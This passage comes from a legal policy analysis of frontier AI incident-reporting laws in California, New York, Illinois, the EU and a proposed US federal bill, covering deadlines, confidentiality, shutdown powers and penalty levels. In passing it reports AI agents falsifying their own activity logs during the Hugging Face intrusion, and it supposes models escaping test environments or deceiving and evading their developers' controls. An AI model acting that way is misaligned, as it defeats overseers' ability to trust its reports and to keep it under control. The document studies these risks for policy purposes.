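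The frontier AI framework may provide an indirect remedy, because a large frontier developer must describe in it how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promises in its framework that a named team will assess every serious alert within 48 hours, and then leaves one unassessed for three weeks, it has broken its own framework, whatever "discovering" means. But each developer writes its own promises and can keep them vague.

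### The 24-hour rule

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident threatens someone with imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

Thefts of weights and losses of control count as critical safety incidents only after they have hurt someone. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack, and nobody had yet been hurt, the 24-hour rule would not apply. The rule covers the risk of further harm after a first injury, and some cases of deception. The FRONTIER Act's version would require developers to warn of such an attack before anyone was hurt, because the bill drops the injury condition for theft and loss of control.

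In California and New York, it is unclear whether the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report or the developer must send both. The ordinary duty is "subject to" the 24-hour paragraph, so a developer could argue that in an emergency the ordinary duty no longer applies and a call to the police is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum seems to read New York's act this way, since it describes the window as "shortened to 24 hours". Davis Wright Tremaine treats the two as separate deadlines.

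The second view is more convincing. The two communications go to different recipients for different purposes, and the urgent one has no prescribed contents. Both states require the receiving office to review incident reports and publish anonymised totals each year. Those totals would leave out the most dangerous incidents if notifying a local police force satisfied the whole reporting duty. "Subject to" can simply mean that the urgent notice comes first.

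Under the Illinois text, both the ordinary reporting duty and the emergency duty apply, because neither is made "subject to" the other. By contrast, the federal bill imposes the 72-hour duty "except as provided in" the emergency paragraph, which requires developers to report to a law enforcement agency. Read literally, this means the Commerce Department might never receive a report of the most urgent cases. This is probably a drafting error, which Congress could correct with a few words.

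The requirement that the authority be appropriate "based on the nature of that incident and as required by law" is also awkwardly worded. A court would probably reject a reading that would limit the rule to cases where another law already requires disclosure, because the rule would then add nothing.

A single early filing might satisfy both duties in California and Illinois, because the ordinary recipient there is an emergency management agency, which is arguably a public safety agency. A single filing is less likely to satisfy both in New York, where the ordinary recipient is a financial regulator.

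### A worked timeline

Suppose someone steals the weights of a frontier model and a person is injured as a result. The developer receives the first signs on Monday 4 January 2027 at 09:00, three days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. By Wednesday 6 January at 17:00, it has facts that support a reasonable belief that both the theft and the injury occurred. Its safety committee makes a formal determination on Monday 11 January at 12:00.

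The table gives the deadline for each starting point. Reporting windows counted in days exclude the first day, as is usual, and all times are in one time zone.

| Rule | From first signs (4 January, 09:00) | From reasonable belief (6 January, 17:00) | From determination (11 January, 12:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Tuesday 19 January | Thursday 21 January | Tuesday 26 January |
| New York, 72 hours | Thursday 7 January, 09:00, if the signs were already sufficient | Saturday 9 January, 17:00 | Thursday 14 January, 12:00, on the lenient reading |
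| Illinois, 72 hours | Thursday 7 January, 09:00, if the signs were already sufficient | Saturday 9 January, 17:00 | Not a trigger |
| State 24-hour rule | Tuesday 5 January, 09:00 | Thursday 7 January, 17:00 | Tuesday 12 January, 12:00 |
| EU Code, theft of weights, 5 days | Saturday 9 January | Monday 11 January | Saturday 16 January |
| EU Code, death, 10 days | Thursday 14 January | Saturday 16 January | Thursday 21 January |
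| EU Code, serious injury, 15 days | Tuesday 19 January | Thursday 21 January | Tuesday 26 January |

On these facts, the Illinois deadline is Saturday at 17:00 for both offices. New York's deadline is the same on the strict reading, but 115 hours later on the lenient one, at noon the following Thursday. A regulator might argue that Monday's signs were enough for a reasonable belief, which would bring both deadlines forward to Thursday 7 January at 09:00. The developer's note that it formed a belief on Wednesday would not settle the matter, because the test depends on the facts the developer had.

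The statutes do not extend a deadline that falls on a weekend. General state rules on counting time sometimes move a deadline to the next working day, but a developer could not safely rely on them when the reporting period is set in hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only if danger continues, for example because the thief still has the model and has threatened to use it again. The clock starts when the developer discovers that danger, which could be at any of the three moments or at another time. If the developer discovers it on Wednesday at 17:00, it must alert an appropriate authority by Thursday at 17:00. It must also file the ordinary report in Illinois by Saturday and, on the better reading, in New York by Saturday and in California within the 15-day limit. On the replacement reading, California and New York would require only Thursday's notice.

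In the EU, the five-day window for theft would set the first deadline. A theft of the model's weights obviously involves the model, so the company would probably count as aware early, perhaps from Monday's signs. If the five days ran from Wednesday instead, the initial report would be due on Monday 11 January. If the company filed that day, its first update would be due by 8 February. If it resolved the incident on 1 March, the final report would be due by 30 April.

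If the FRONTIER Act had been law, its ordinary deadline would have been no later than the Illinois one. It could have been earlier because the bill doesn't require an injury. For example, if the developer had first reasonably believed on Tuesday that the theft had occurred, the reporting period would have started that day.

The differences grow much larger when the determination is delayed. If the committee had not decided until 1 March, the most lenient readings of the California and New York laws would have set deadlines of 16 March, ten weeks after the first signs, and 4 March respectively. The Illinois deadline would still have been 9 January.

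### Speed against accuracy

New York's governor and legislators negotiated over whether to give developers 72 hours or 15 days to report. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that companies may find the 72-hour deadline difficult to meet, since "usually when something goes wrong, there is lots of chaos" while people work out how and why. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up procedures for distinguishing technical bugs from critical safety incidents in time.

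The state laws reduce much of this concern because they require little information. A developer can give a date and a short description without knowing the root cause. The hardest item is the explanation of why the event qualifies, which requires a legal judgment, but a developer can say that it is reporting on a reasonable belief and correct the report later. The bans on false statements about catastrophic risk exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest early mistake should not expose the developer to a penalty.

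A short reporting window also helps preserve evidence. act legal, explaining the Commission's reasoning on serious incidents in the EU, notes that the relevant information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a provider notices a problem. A three-day reporting deadline doesn't preserve records by itself, but it gives a company a strong reason to start collecting them.

#### The EU's data-breach rule

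The best-known precedent is Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. A company must notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, "where feasible". If it takes longer, it must give reasons. It may supply the information in phases. European data protection authorities consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short initial investigation before that point.

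New York and Illinois copied the number of hours from the data-breach rule, but their laws leave out the words "where feasible" and the procedure for explaining a delay. The data-breach rule, however, requires more detail in the notice, including the likely consequences and the measures taken, and covers far more events, at companies of every size.

EU governments now want to loosen that rule. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on data protection and cyber reporting. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), they propose longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but no obligation has changed yet. This is some evidence that a 72-hour deadline is burdensome when the threshold for reporting is low. It is weaker evidence against a 72-hour deadline for critical safety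 incidents, which should be very rare and involve a few large companies.

#### American cyber reporting

US federal policy is moving towards the shorter window. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). As in Illinois, the 72 hours start when the operator reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The shorter limit for ransoms makes sense, because a company knows when it has paid one. Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026) describes forthcoming rules that also set a 72-hour limit for government contractors.

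However, the infrastructure law provides no evidence yet of whether the window works, because it has produced no mandatory reports more than four years after Congress passed it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency missed its statutory deadline for writing the detailed rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting White House review.

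The long preparation did expose a different problem with short windows, which is duplicate reporting. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a Government Accountability Office panel that heard how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The theft in the timeline above would involve at least four American and European jurisdictions in its first week, when the developer's security staff would be busiest. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new federal rule to existing requirements.

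As a partial remedy, the state AI laws let each state designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that opts to follow the federal standard then also meets the state's reporting duty, though in New York it must still send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. The infrastructure law probably would not qualify in any of the three states, because it was not written to address catastrophic risk from AI. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are a much closer match.

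#### What a developer can know in three days

The Hugging Face intrusion gives a rough idea of which deadlines are feasible. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026 and announced its involvement the next day, so a developer can produce a date and a short description quickly. A 72-hour window starting on 20 July would have closed on 23 July, and a 15-day window on 4 August. OpenAI published its detailed account three weeks after 4 August.

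California's extra 12 days would therefore have made little difference to what OpenAI could explain, and would have delayed the first notice. A short deadline for a brief notice, followed by required updates, would suit the way such investigations unfold. The EU Code comes closest to this design, while the state laws don't require updates. The evidence that agents had falsified their own activity logs became public only in late August. If OpenAI had filed a brief notice under a state law in July, that law would not have required it to submit this evidence later.

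## What authorities do with the reports

Every American office that receives a critical safety incident report must review it, but none of the three state laws defines a review or sets a deadline for one. Officials need not reply to the developer, investigate the incident or tell anyone else about it. The reporting sections do not oblige the developer to answer questions, even if the short description leaves out something important. The offices don't have to read reports from members of the public, though these may sometimes reveal more than developers' reports, since outside researchers brought the German wiki case to light.

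| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who else may see the reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Regulators abroad, under confidentiality arrangements |
| Secrecy and security risks when sharing | Must "strongly consider" | May consider | Must "strongly consider" | Must protect confidential information |
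| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Case by case |
| First annual summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | No equivalent |

### Who else may see a report

Illinois developers also file with the Attorney General, so the official who can sue for penalties receives every report from the start. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires New York's office to consider forwarding reports to the state's Attorney General. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward them to "appropriate state agencies", which would include the Attorney General's department, but is not required to. Direct filing removes the risk that enforcement lawyers never hear about an incident. However, a company's lawyers will draft the report with a lawsuit in mind, and a guarded answer on such a short form may reveal very little.

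New York's list of possible recipients is the widest. "Other governmental entities" could include another state or a foreign regulator, and the office may consider the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate. The California and Illinois lists don't mention other states, and their references to state agencies most naturally mean their own. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential reports between states. New York is well placed to use it because its office is part of a financial regulator, but California and Illinois might be unable to send their own reports in return.

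None of the three lists includes other developers. If one company's model finds a way out of a common type of test environment, its competitors need to know most urgently. California already supports this kind of exchange in cybersecurity. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that hosts the AI reporting portal, also offers public bodies free enrolment in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The frontier AI laws create no such channel between developers, though officials could still issue a general warning without sharing the report itself.

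Before sharing a report, California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still share it. California's rules are tighter for the regular summaries of risk from internal use. According to Counsel Stack, only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the clause on passing reports to other bodies doesn't mention them. New York's clause does mention them, so its office could send a company's summary to another government.

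Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, but does not prevent authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings. The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to a report about a general-purpose model.

### Public-records exemptions

Journalists and researchers can't use state records laws to obtain incident reports or summaries of internal risk. Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. Under the EU's rules on access to documents, by contrast, the Commission can withhold a document to protect commercial interests only if no overriding public interest favours disclosure. A requester could therefore argue that such an interest exists, though the argument would often fail.

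Two of the state exemptions contain apparent drafting errors. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the exemption for whistleblowers' reports covers those made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 concerns duties under other laws. New York's exemption for summaries of internal risk cites section 1421, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read both clauses as the legislatures intended, but an employee deciding whether to contact the Illinois authorities might want more certainty.

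A state can't exempt the copy of a report it sends to a federal agency from the federal Freedom of Information Act, although that act has its own exceptions for trade secrets and national security. An exemption from a records law also doesn't automatically prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit.

### Annual summaries and anonymity

Each state requires a yearly summary for the governor and legislature instead of the reports themselves, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents its officials have reviewed. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In New York and Illinois, they must also cover other developments relevant to the law and may recommend amendments to it. An incident reported to Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary until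 two years later.

California's first summary is due within weeks, on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. The entry has a column for a link to the finished document.

Combining incidents in a summary hides which company was involved only if there are many companies or many incidents. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so readers will know most of the candidates. If the list has six names and the summary records one incident, each of the five uninvolved companies can rule itself out, leaving five candidates. A detail such as the month or the type of incident could then identify the company. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details from reports by pilots and others before releasing them, but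 it receives tens of thousands of reports a year, while frontier AI laws may produce none in some years.

The California summary will run into this difficulty right away because it covers the year of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the total were zero, readers would infer that no developer, including OpenAI, had filed a report that officials counted as a critical safety incident. Most readers would suspect OpenAI if the total were one, even if another company had filed the report. Officials could avoid this by leaving out the number, but legislators would then learn almost nothing.

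An event that kills dozens of people will already be public, so anonymity matters least for the worst incidents. It matters most for deception by a model, which the developer may be the only one to notice. In those cases, officials could describe how the model evaded its controls and what stopped it, while omitting the date, the product and any flaws that attackers could still use. Legislators would learn more from this description than from a count of incidents.

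### Following a federal standard instead

Once a state has designated a federal reporting standard as equivalent, a developer that wants to follow it must declare that intent to the state. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violating that standard also violates state law. Guidance documents can qualify, so a state could enforce federal advice that was voluntary when issued.

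The effect of the declaration varies by state. In New York, it replaces only the duty to report incidents, so the developer must still send its summaries of internal risk, along with copies of its federal incident reports. In California, it covers the whole reporting section, but the duty to send summaries still applies because it is in a different section. In Illinois, the developer is deemed compliant with the entire act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, which helps explain why Illinois accepts only a standard that also requires equivalent independent audits.

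California and Illinois do not require developers to send them copies of federal reports. If California designated a standard under which developers report only to the federal government, its emergency office could lose the information it needs for the annual summary. New York prevents this by requiring copies, which adds little work for developers because they have already written the reports.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. Cal OES's portal page mentions none, the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect, and Congress has not passed a reporting law for frontier AI. California and New York may designate a standard but don't have to. The Illinois agency must designate at least one, but can't until a suitable standard exists. The EU's rules don't qualify in any state because the substitution clauses cover only federal standards, so a developer that has filed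 the much longer EU report must still file the short state reports.

### Staff, money and triage

Governor Newsom's 2026–27 budget proposal included two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office would have 1,914 positions in total. The agenda describes the SB 53 money as paying for the two reporting channels and does not mention analysing the reports. The Attorney General's department would receive eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year.

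In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both proposals open. The staff also noted that the earlier fiscal analysis had left out the emergency office's costs because of late amendments to SB 53.

Two people can probably read every incident report filed under the narrow definitions. The summaries of internal risk take more work. If six large developers each filed one every three months, the office would receive 24 a year, and checking them would take someone who understands how laboratories test models. The office now employs at least one person with relevant experience, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53.

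Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that New York's AI oversight office had its first full-time employee, little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. By mid-November the office had been named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust and had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

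New York and Illinois charge large developers fees that could pay for more staff if the work grows, and the Illinois agency can add any deficit from earlier years to its fees. California proposed to use its General Fund, where AI oversight competes with other state programs for money.

Cal OES's portal page gives no criteria for sorting reports by urgency. Officials would presumably want to know first whether the danger is continuing and whether other models share the weakness, but the form includes neither question. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They recommend that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents. The two recommendations depend on each other, since longer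 reports are of little use if the office receiving them can't assess them.

### The power to stop a model

SB 53's findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, state that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". However, none of the three state laws gives officials the power to suspend a model after receiving a report. If a developer reported that its model had escaped and injured someone, officials could alert the police, the governor or the federal government, but they could not use the frontier AI law to order the company to switch the model off.

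Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. A serious-incident report does not start this process automatically. The power applies to models on the market, so it may not cover a prototype that a company uses only in its own tests.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting the development or deployment of frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary for the U.S. House of Representatives text. The Secretary could act even if no one had filed a report, but would often depend on the developer for information. The apparent drafting error in the bill's 24-hour rule could keep the most urgent warnings from reaching the department. The bill would also displace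 state laws on incident reporting, so state reports would not be available as a substitute.

California may seek a similar power. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. Some of these ideas came from a bill the governor had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require developers to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to turn them into law.

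A shutdown power would let officials act on an urgent report, but it could also discourage companies from filing one. A developer that fears losing its main product for a week has a reason to decide that a doubtful incident doesn't need to be reported. The federal bill limits this problem by requiring evidence of imminent danger, because most reports would describe events that are already over. A shutdown order would also work only while the developer controls the model. If thieves have copied the weights, shutting down the developer's servers does not stop the stolen copy.

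## Penalties for failing to report or comply

In California, a developer that conceals a critical safety incident or reports it late risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a statute, without a criminal conviction. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one. The EU ties its maximum to worldwide revenue, so the largest developers could owe hundreds of times more there.

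| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
| Illinois act | Large frontier developers | Same as New York | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
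| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | AI companies that disobey an order or neglect certain other duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | All frontier developers | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |
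| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Anyone the order binds | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for a wilful breach | US Attorney General |

### What the penalties cover

California's act makes a large frontier developer liable if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident as the act requires, or breaks its own frontier AI framework. New York penalizes the same violations, and Illinois adds failing to obtain the yearly independent audit.

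A late report counts as a violation because the duty includes the deadline. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the delay hurt anyone or that the company intended it. In all three states the amount of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but the statutes contain no method for measuring it. A court could consider the company's intent, its size or its willingness to come forward, but none of these factors appears in the penalty clauses. California's figure was added late, and the penalty was still "unspecified" when a California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of SB 53.

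New York and Illinois separately penalize large developers that operate without a current disclosure statement or leave false information in one. The New York State Senate's text sets the penalty at a fixed $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the scheme's running costs. The office inside the Department of Financial Services can impose the penalty after a hearing, without going to court, although officials may decide not to charge it. The Attorney General could also argue that a missing statement is a missing document, which would allow a further penalty of up to $1 million.

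The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules. It can also fine a provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers, denies access to a model for evaluation or ignores a request to restrict it. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments under the Code of Practice. It doesn't have to sue first, but the provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

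South Korea's penalty is much smaller and less direct. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys the order. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its transparency and reporting rules, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. "Very large" developers that obstruct the organisations assessing their safety measures would face the same daily maximum. A missing disclosure statement would cost $10,000 a day, though the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, omits this amount.

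Breaching an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model would carry a far larger penalty, of up to $10 million per violation per day. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped it evade the order. A person, such as an executive, who wilfully broke the order or directed someone else to could also face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison. The developer couldn't argue in the penalty case that a final order was invalid. It would have to challenge the order separately, and comply in the meantime unless a court suspended the order.

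### Smaller developers have a duty but no penalty

California, New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses apply only to large developers. Suppose a start-up has trained a frontier model and earned $400 million last year. If thieves steal the model and use it to injure someone, the start-up must report the incident in all three states, but none of the three acts provides a fine if it doesn't. The acts also forbid the start-up to omit a transparency report or lie about catastrophic risk, but they provide no fine for either.

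The revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not be subject to the penalty clauses until 1 January 2028.

California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This explains why small developers have fewer duties, but it is a weaker reason for giving them a duty that can't be enforced with a fine, since a company with little revenue may still have a very capable model.

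State officials might be able to enforce these requirements through other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, and seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 preserves existing remedies, so the Attorney General could apparently use this law against SB 53 violations. A small developer would argue that the legislature deliberately left small developers out of SB 53's penalty clause. New York's Attorney General can sue businesses over repeated or persistent illegality, but a single unreported incident might not qualify.

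The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, avoided the gap by applying both the duties and the penalties only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would instead make every frontier developer liable. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, praised the bill for letting "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The bill would exempt them from the frameworks and audits but would still fine them for failing to report an incident.

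The EU's €15 million alternative has the greatest effect on companies that the state penalties don't cover. It exceeds 3% of turnover for any provider with less than €500 million in revenue, so the start-up in the example could owe up to €15 million in the EU and nothing under the three state acts.

### Why "per violation" leaves the total uncertain

The state laws limit the penalty for each violation but not the total, and none defines a violation. A developer that never reports an incident could have committed one violation, or one for each day it failed to report.

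The single-violation reading is stronger. New York and Illinois impose daily penalties for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing incident report, which suggests that their legislators chose not to use them here. California's act has no daily penalties, and its legislature directed courts to interpret the act liberally, so the Attorney General would have a little more room to argue against that reading there. When a draft of the federal bill included daily penalties, IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, treated them as a major change, writing that the draft would "vastly expand the liability caps" in the state laws.

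Even without a daily count, one incident can produce several violations. Imagine that, after the Illinois framework rules begin in 2028, a large developer conceals an incident, publishes a statement that no such incident has occurred, and ignores the response procedure in its framework. That is arguably three violations in each state:

- California: 3 × $1 million = $3 million
- New York: $1 million + 2 × $3 million = $7 million
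- Illinois: $1 million + 2 × $3 million = $7 million

The combined maximum is $17 million, assuming a "subsequent" violation can be part of the same lawsuit as the first. If a court held that the higher limit applied only after an earlier judgment against the company, the New York and Illinois totals would fall to $3 million each, and the combined maximum to $9 million. In Illinois, a developer that reported to neither of the two required offices has arguably committed two violations.

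Courts have sometimes counted very large numbers of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the court counted individual communications, such as brochures, as separate violations and found more than 240,000. If a developer repeated a false safety claim in many places, a similar argument could be made that each repetition is a separate violation. A failure to report an incident gives a court fewer acts to count, and constitutional limits on excessive fines would constrain the total if a court multiplied $1 million by thousands of violations.

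### The formulas legislators abandoned

Earlier bills would have allowed much larger penalties. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have capped them at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, at average cloud prices, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). If that computing power cost $1 billion, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

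These SB 1047 penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The present state laws have no such condition. A developer that filed a report late, after the danger had passed, would probably have owed nothing under this clause, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. In California today, the same developer could owe up to $1 million, although SB 1047 would have punished dangerous conduct more heavily.

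Legislators added the harm condition and removed criminal penalties after hearing from the technology industry, according to *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a client note by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

A maximum fine based on training cost would fall as better methods let developers train more capable models for less money, even if the danger had grown. Kaplan's account of efficient Claude models suggests that this would already have mattered. Prosecutors would also have needed the developer's records to calculate the maximum, whereas auditors already check a large company's revenue.

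The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, whether or not the violation caused harm. These caps are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the training cost above which both bills covered a newly trained model, so the drafters may have converted SB 1047's percentages into dollars. The 2026 rewrite, part of the governor's deal with the legislature, cut both caps by 90%.

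It also removed the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. That may matter as much as the money, because a court can use an injunction to make a company hand over the missing report rather than only pay a penalty. The FRONTIER Act would provide for both injunctions and penalties.

### The penalties for a company with $20 billion in revenue

The table applies each formula to a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. It assumes one violation in each case and, for SB 1047, a model that cost $1 billion to train.

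| Rule | Maximum | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.015% |
| RAISE Act as first passed, first violation | $10 million | 0.05% |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | 0.15% |
| FRONTIER Act, report 30 days late | $30 million | 0.15% |
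| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.5% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order breached for 30 days | $300 million | 1.5% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% |

The company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to withhold a report for 600 days before its maximum penalty matched the EU's.

For smaller companies, federal penalties can exceed the EU maximum. At $1 billion in revenue, the EU maximum and 30 days of federal penalties are both about $30 million. At $600 million in revenue, 30 days of federal penalties are still about $30 million, or 5% of revenue, while the EU maximum is about $18 million.

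Actual fines are often far below the maximum. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a personal data breach 22 days late, although the maximum fine under the General Data Protection Regulation was at least €10 million. The $600 million figure is therefore a poor guide to what a developer would pay for one late report in Europe, and is more relevant to long or deliberate concealment.

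### Would a fine make a company report?

Economists often analyse penalties with a comparison that Gary Becker made standard in 1968. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is greater than the cost of disclosure.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that officials will discover an unreported incident. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty for not reporting is $200,000. Reporting is cheaper if it takes only $100,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time. But if the company expects the news to leak and cost it a $5 million contract, staying silent is cheaper unless the fine reaches $25 million. A penalty of $1 million a day would reach that amount after 25 days.

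Legislators exempted state incident reports from public-records requests, which makes disclosure less risky, so a modest fine may be enough to get companies to report. If companies stop trusting officials to keep the reports confidential, the same fine will be much less effective.

The chance of detection also varies with the type of incident. It might be only 1% when a model deceives its developer. Even if a report cost just $100,000, the fine would then have to exceed $10 million to deter a developer from staying silent. State penalties are therefore weakest for the incidents that officials are least likely to learn about without a report. Protecting employees who speak up could help more than a higher fine, because it would raise the chance of detection.

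The calculation leaves out much of what a company stands to lose. If exposure of a cover-up would cost it $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits, a 20% chance of detection gives silence an expected cost of about $20 million, of which the $1 million fine contributes only $200,000. Customers may also have contracts that let them leave a supplier that breaks the law, and government agencies may hesitate to hire such a company.

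A frontier developer that hid a serious incident could also face claims under older laws, because the state acts leave existing remedies in place. Uber concealed a 2016 data breach for about a year, and in 2018 agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all fifty states and the District of Columbia. A federal jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing an investigation.

Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to stay silent, since an honest report may bring bad publicity sooner. The people who decide whether to report may not face the later consequences. A manager whose bonus depends on this month's product launch could accept a small chance of disaster next year.

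Fines may also discourage a developer from looking for incidents, particularly in California, where the reporting window opens only on discovery.

### Should the caps be low or high?

The main argument for low caps is that the definitions are hard to apply, especially the one for deception. If misjudging an event could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, companies would report every doubtful one, and important reports would be harder to find. Similarly, American financial institutions file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, partly because they fear penalties for missing one, and investigators follow up on only a small share.

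High penalty caps also give prosecutors more leverage. A company might settle a weak case because it could not risk losing, and its staff might have lawyers approve every sentence they send to the emergency office. With a $1 million cap, a developer has less reason to treat the office as an opponent.

Supporters of high caps can answer that courts must consider severity, so a higher cap need not mean a higher fine for an honest mistake, as the Booking.com case suggests. A low cap matters only in serious cases, where it prevents a court from imposing a larger fine.

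Some evidence also suggests that a small fine can be worse than none. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied how often parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After six of the centres introduced a small fine, late collections there roughly doubled, apparently because parents began to treat the fine as the price of a service. The result may not carry over to frontier developers, because they have lawyers, investors and public reputations. But $1 million is very little for a developer to pay to keep a damaging incident quiet.

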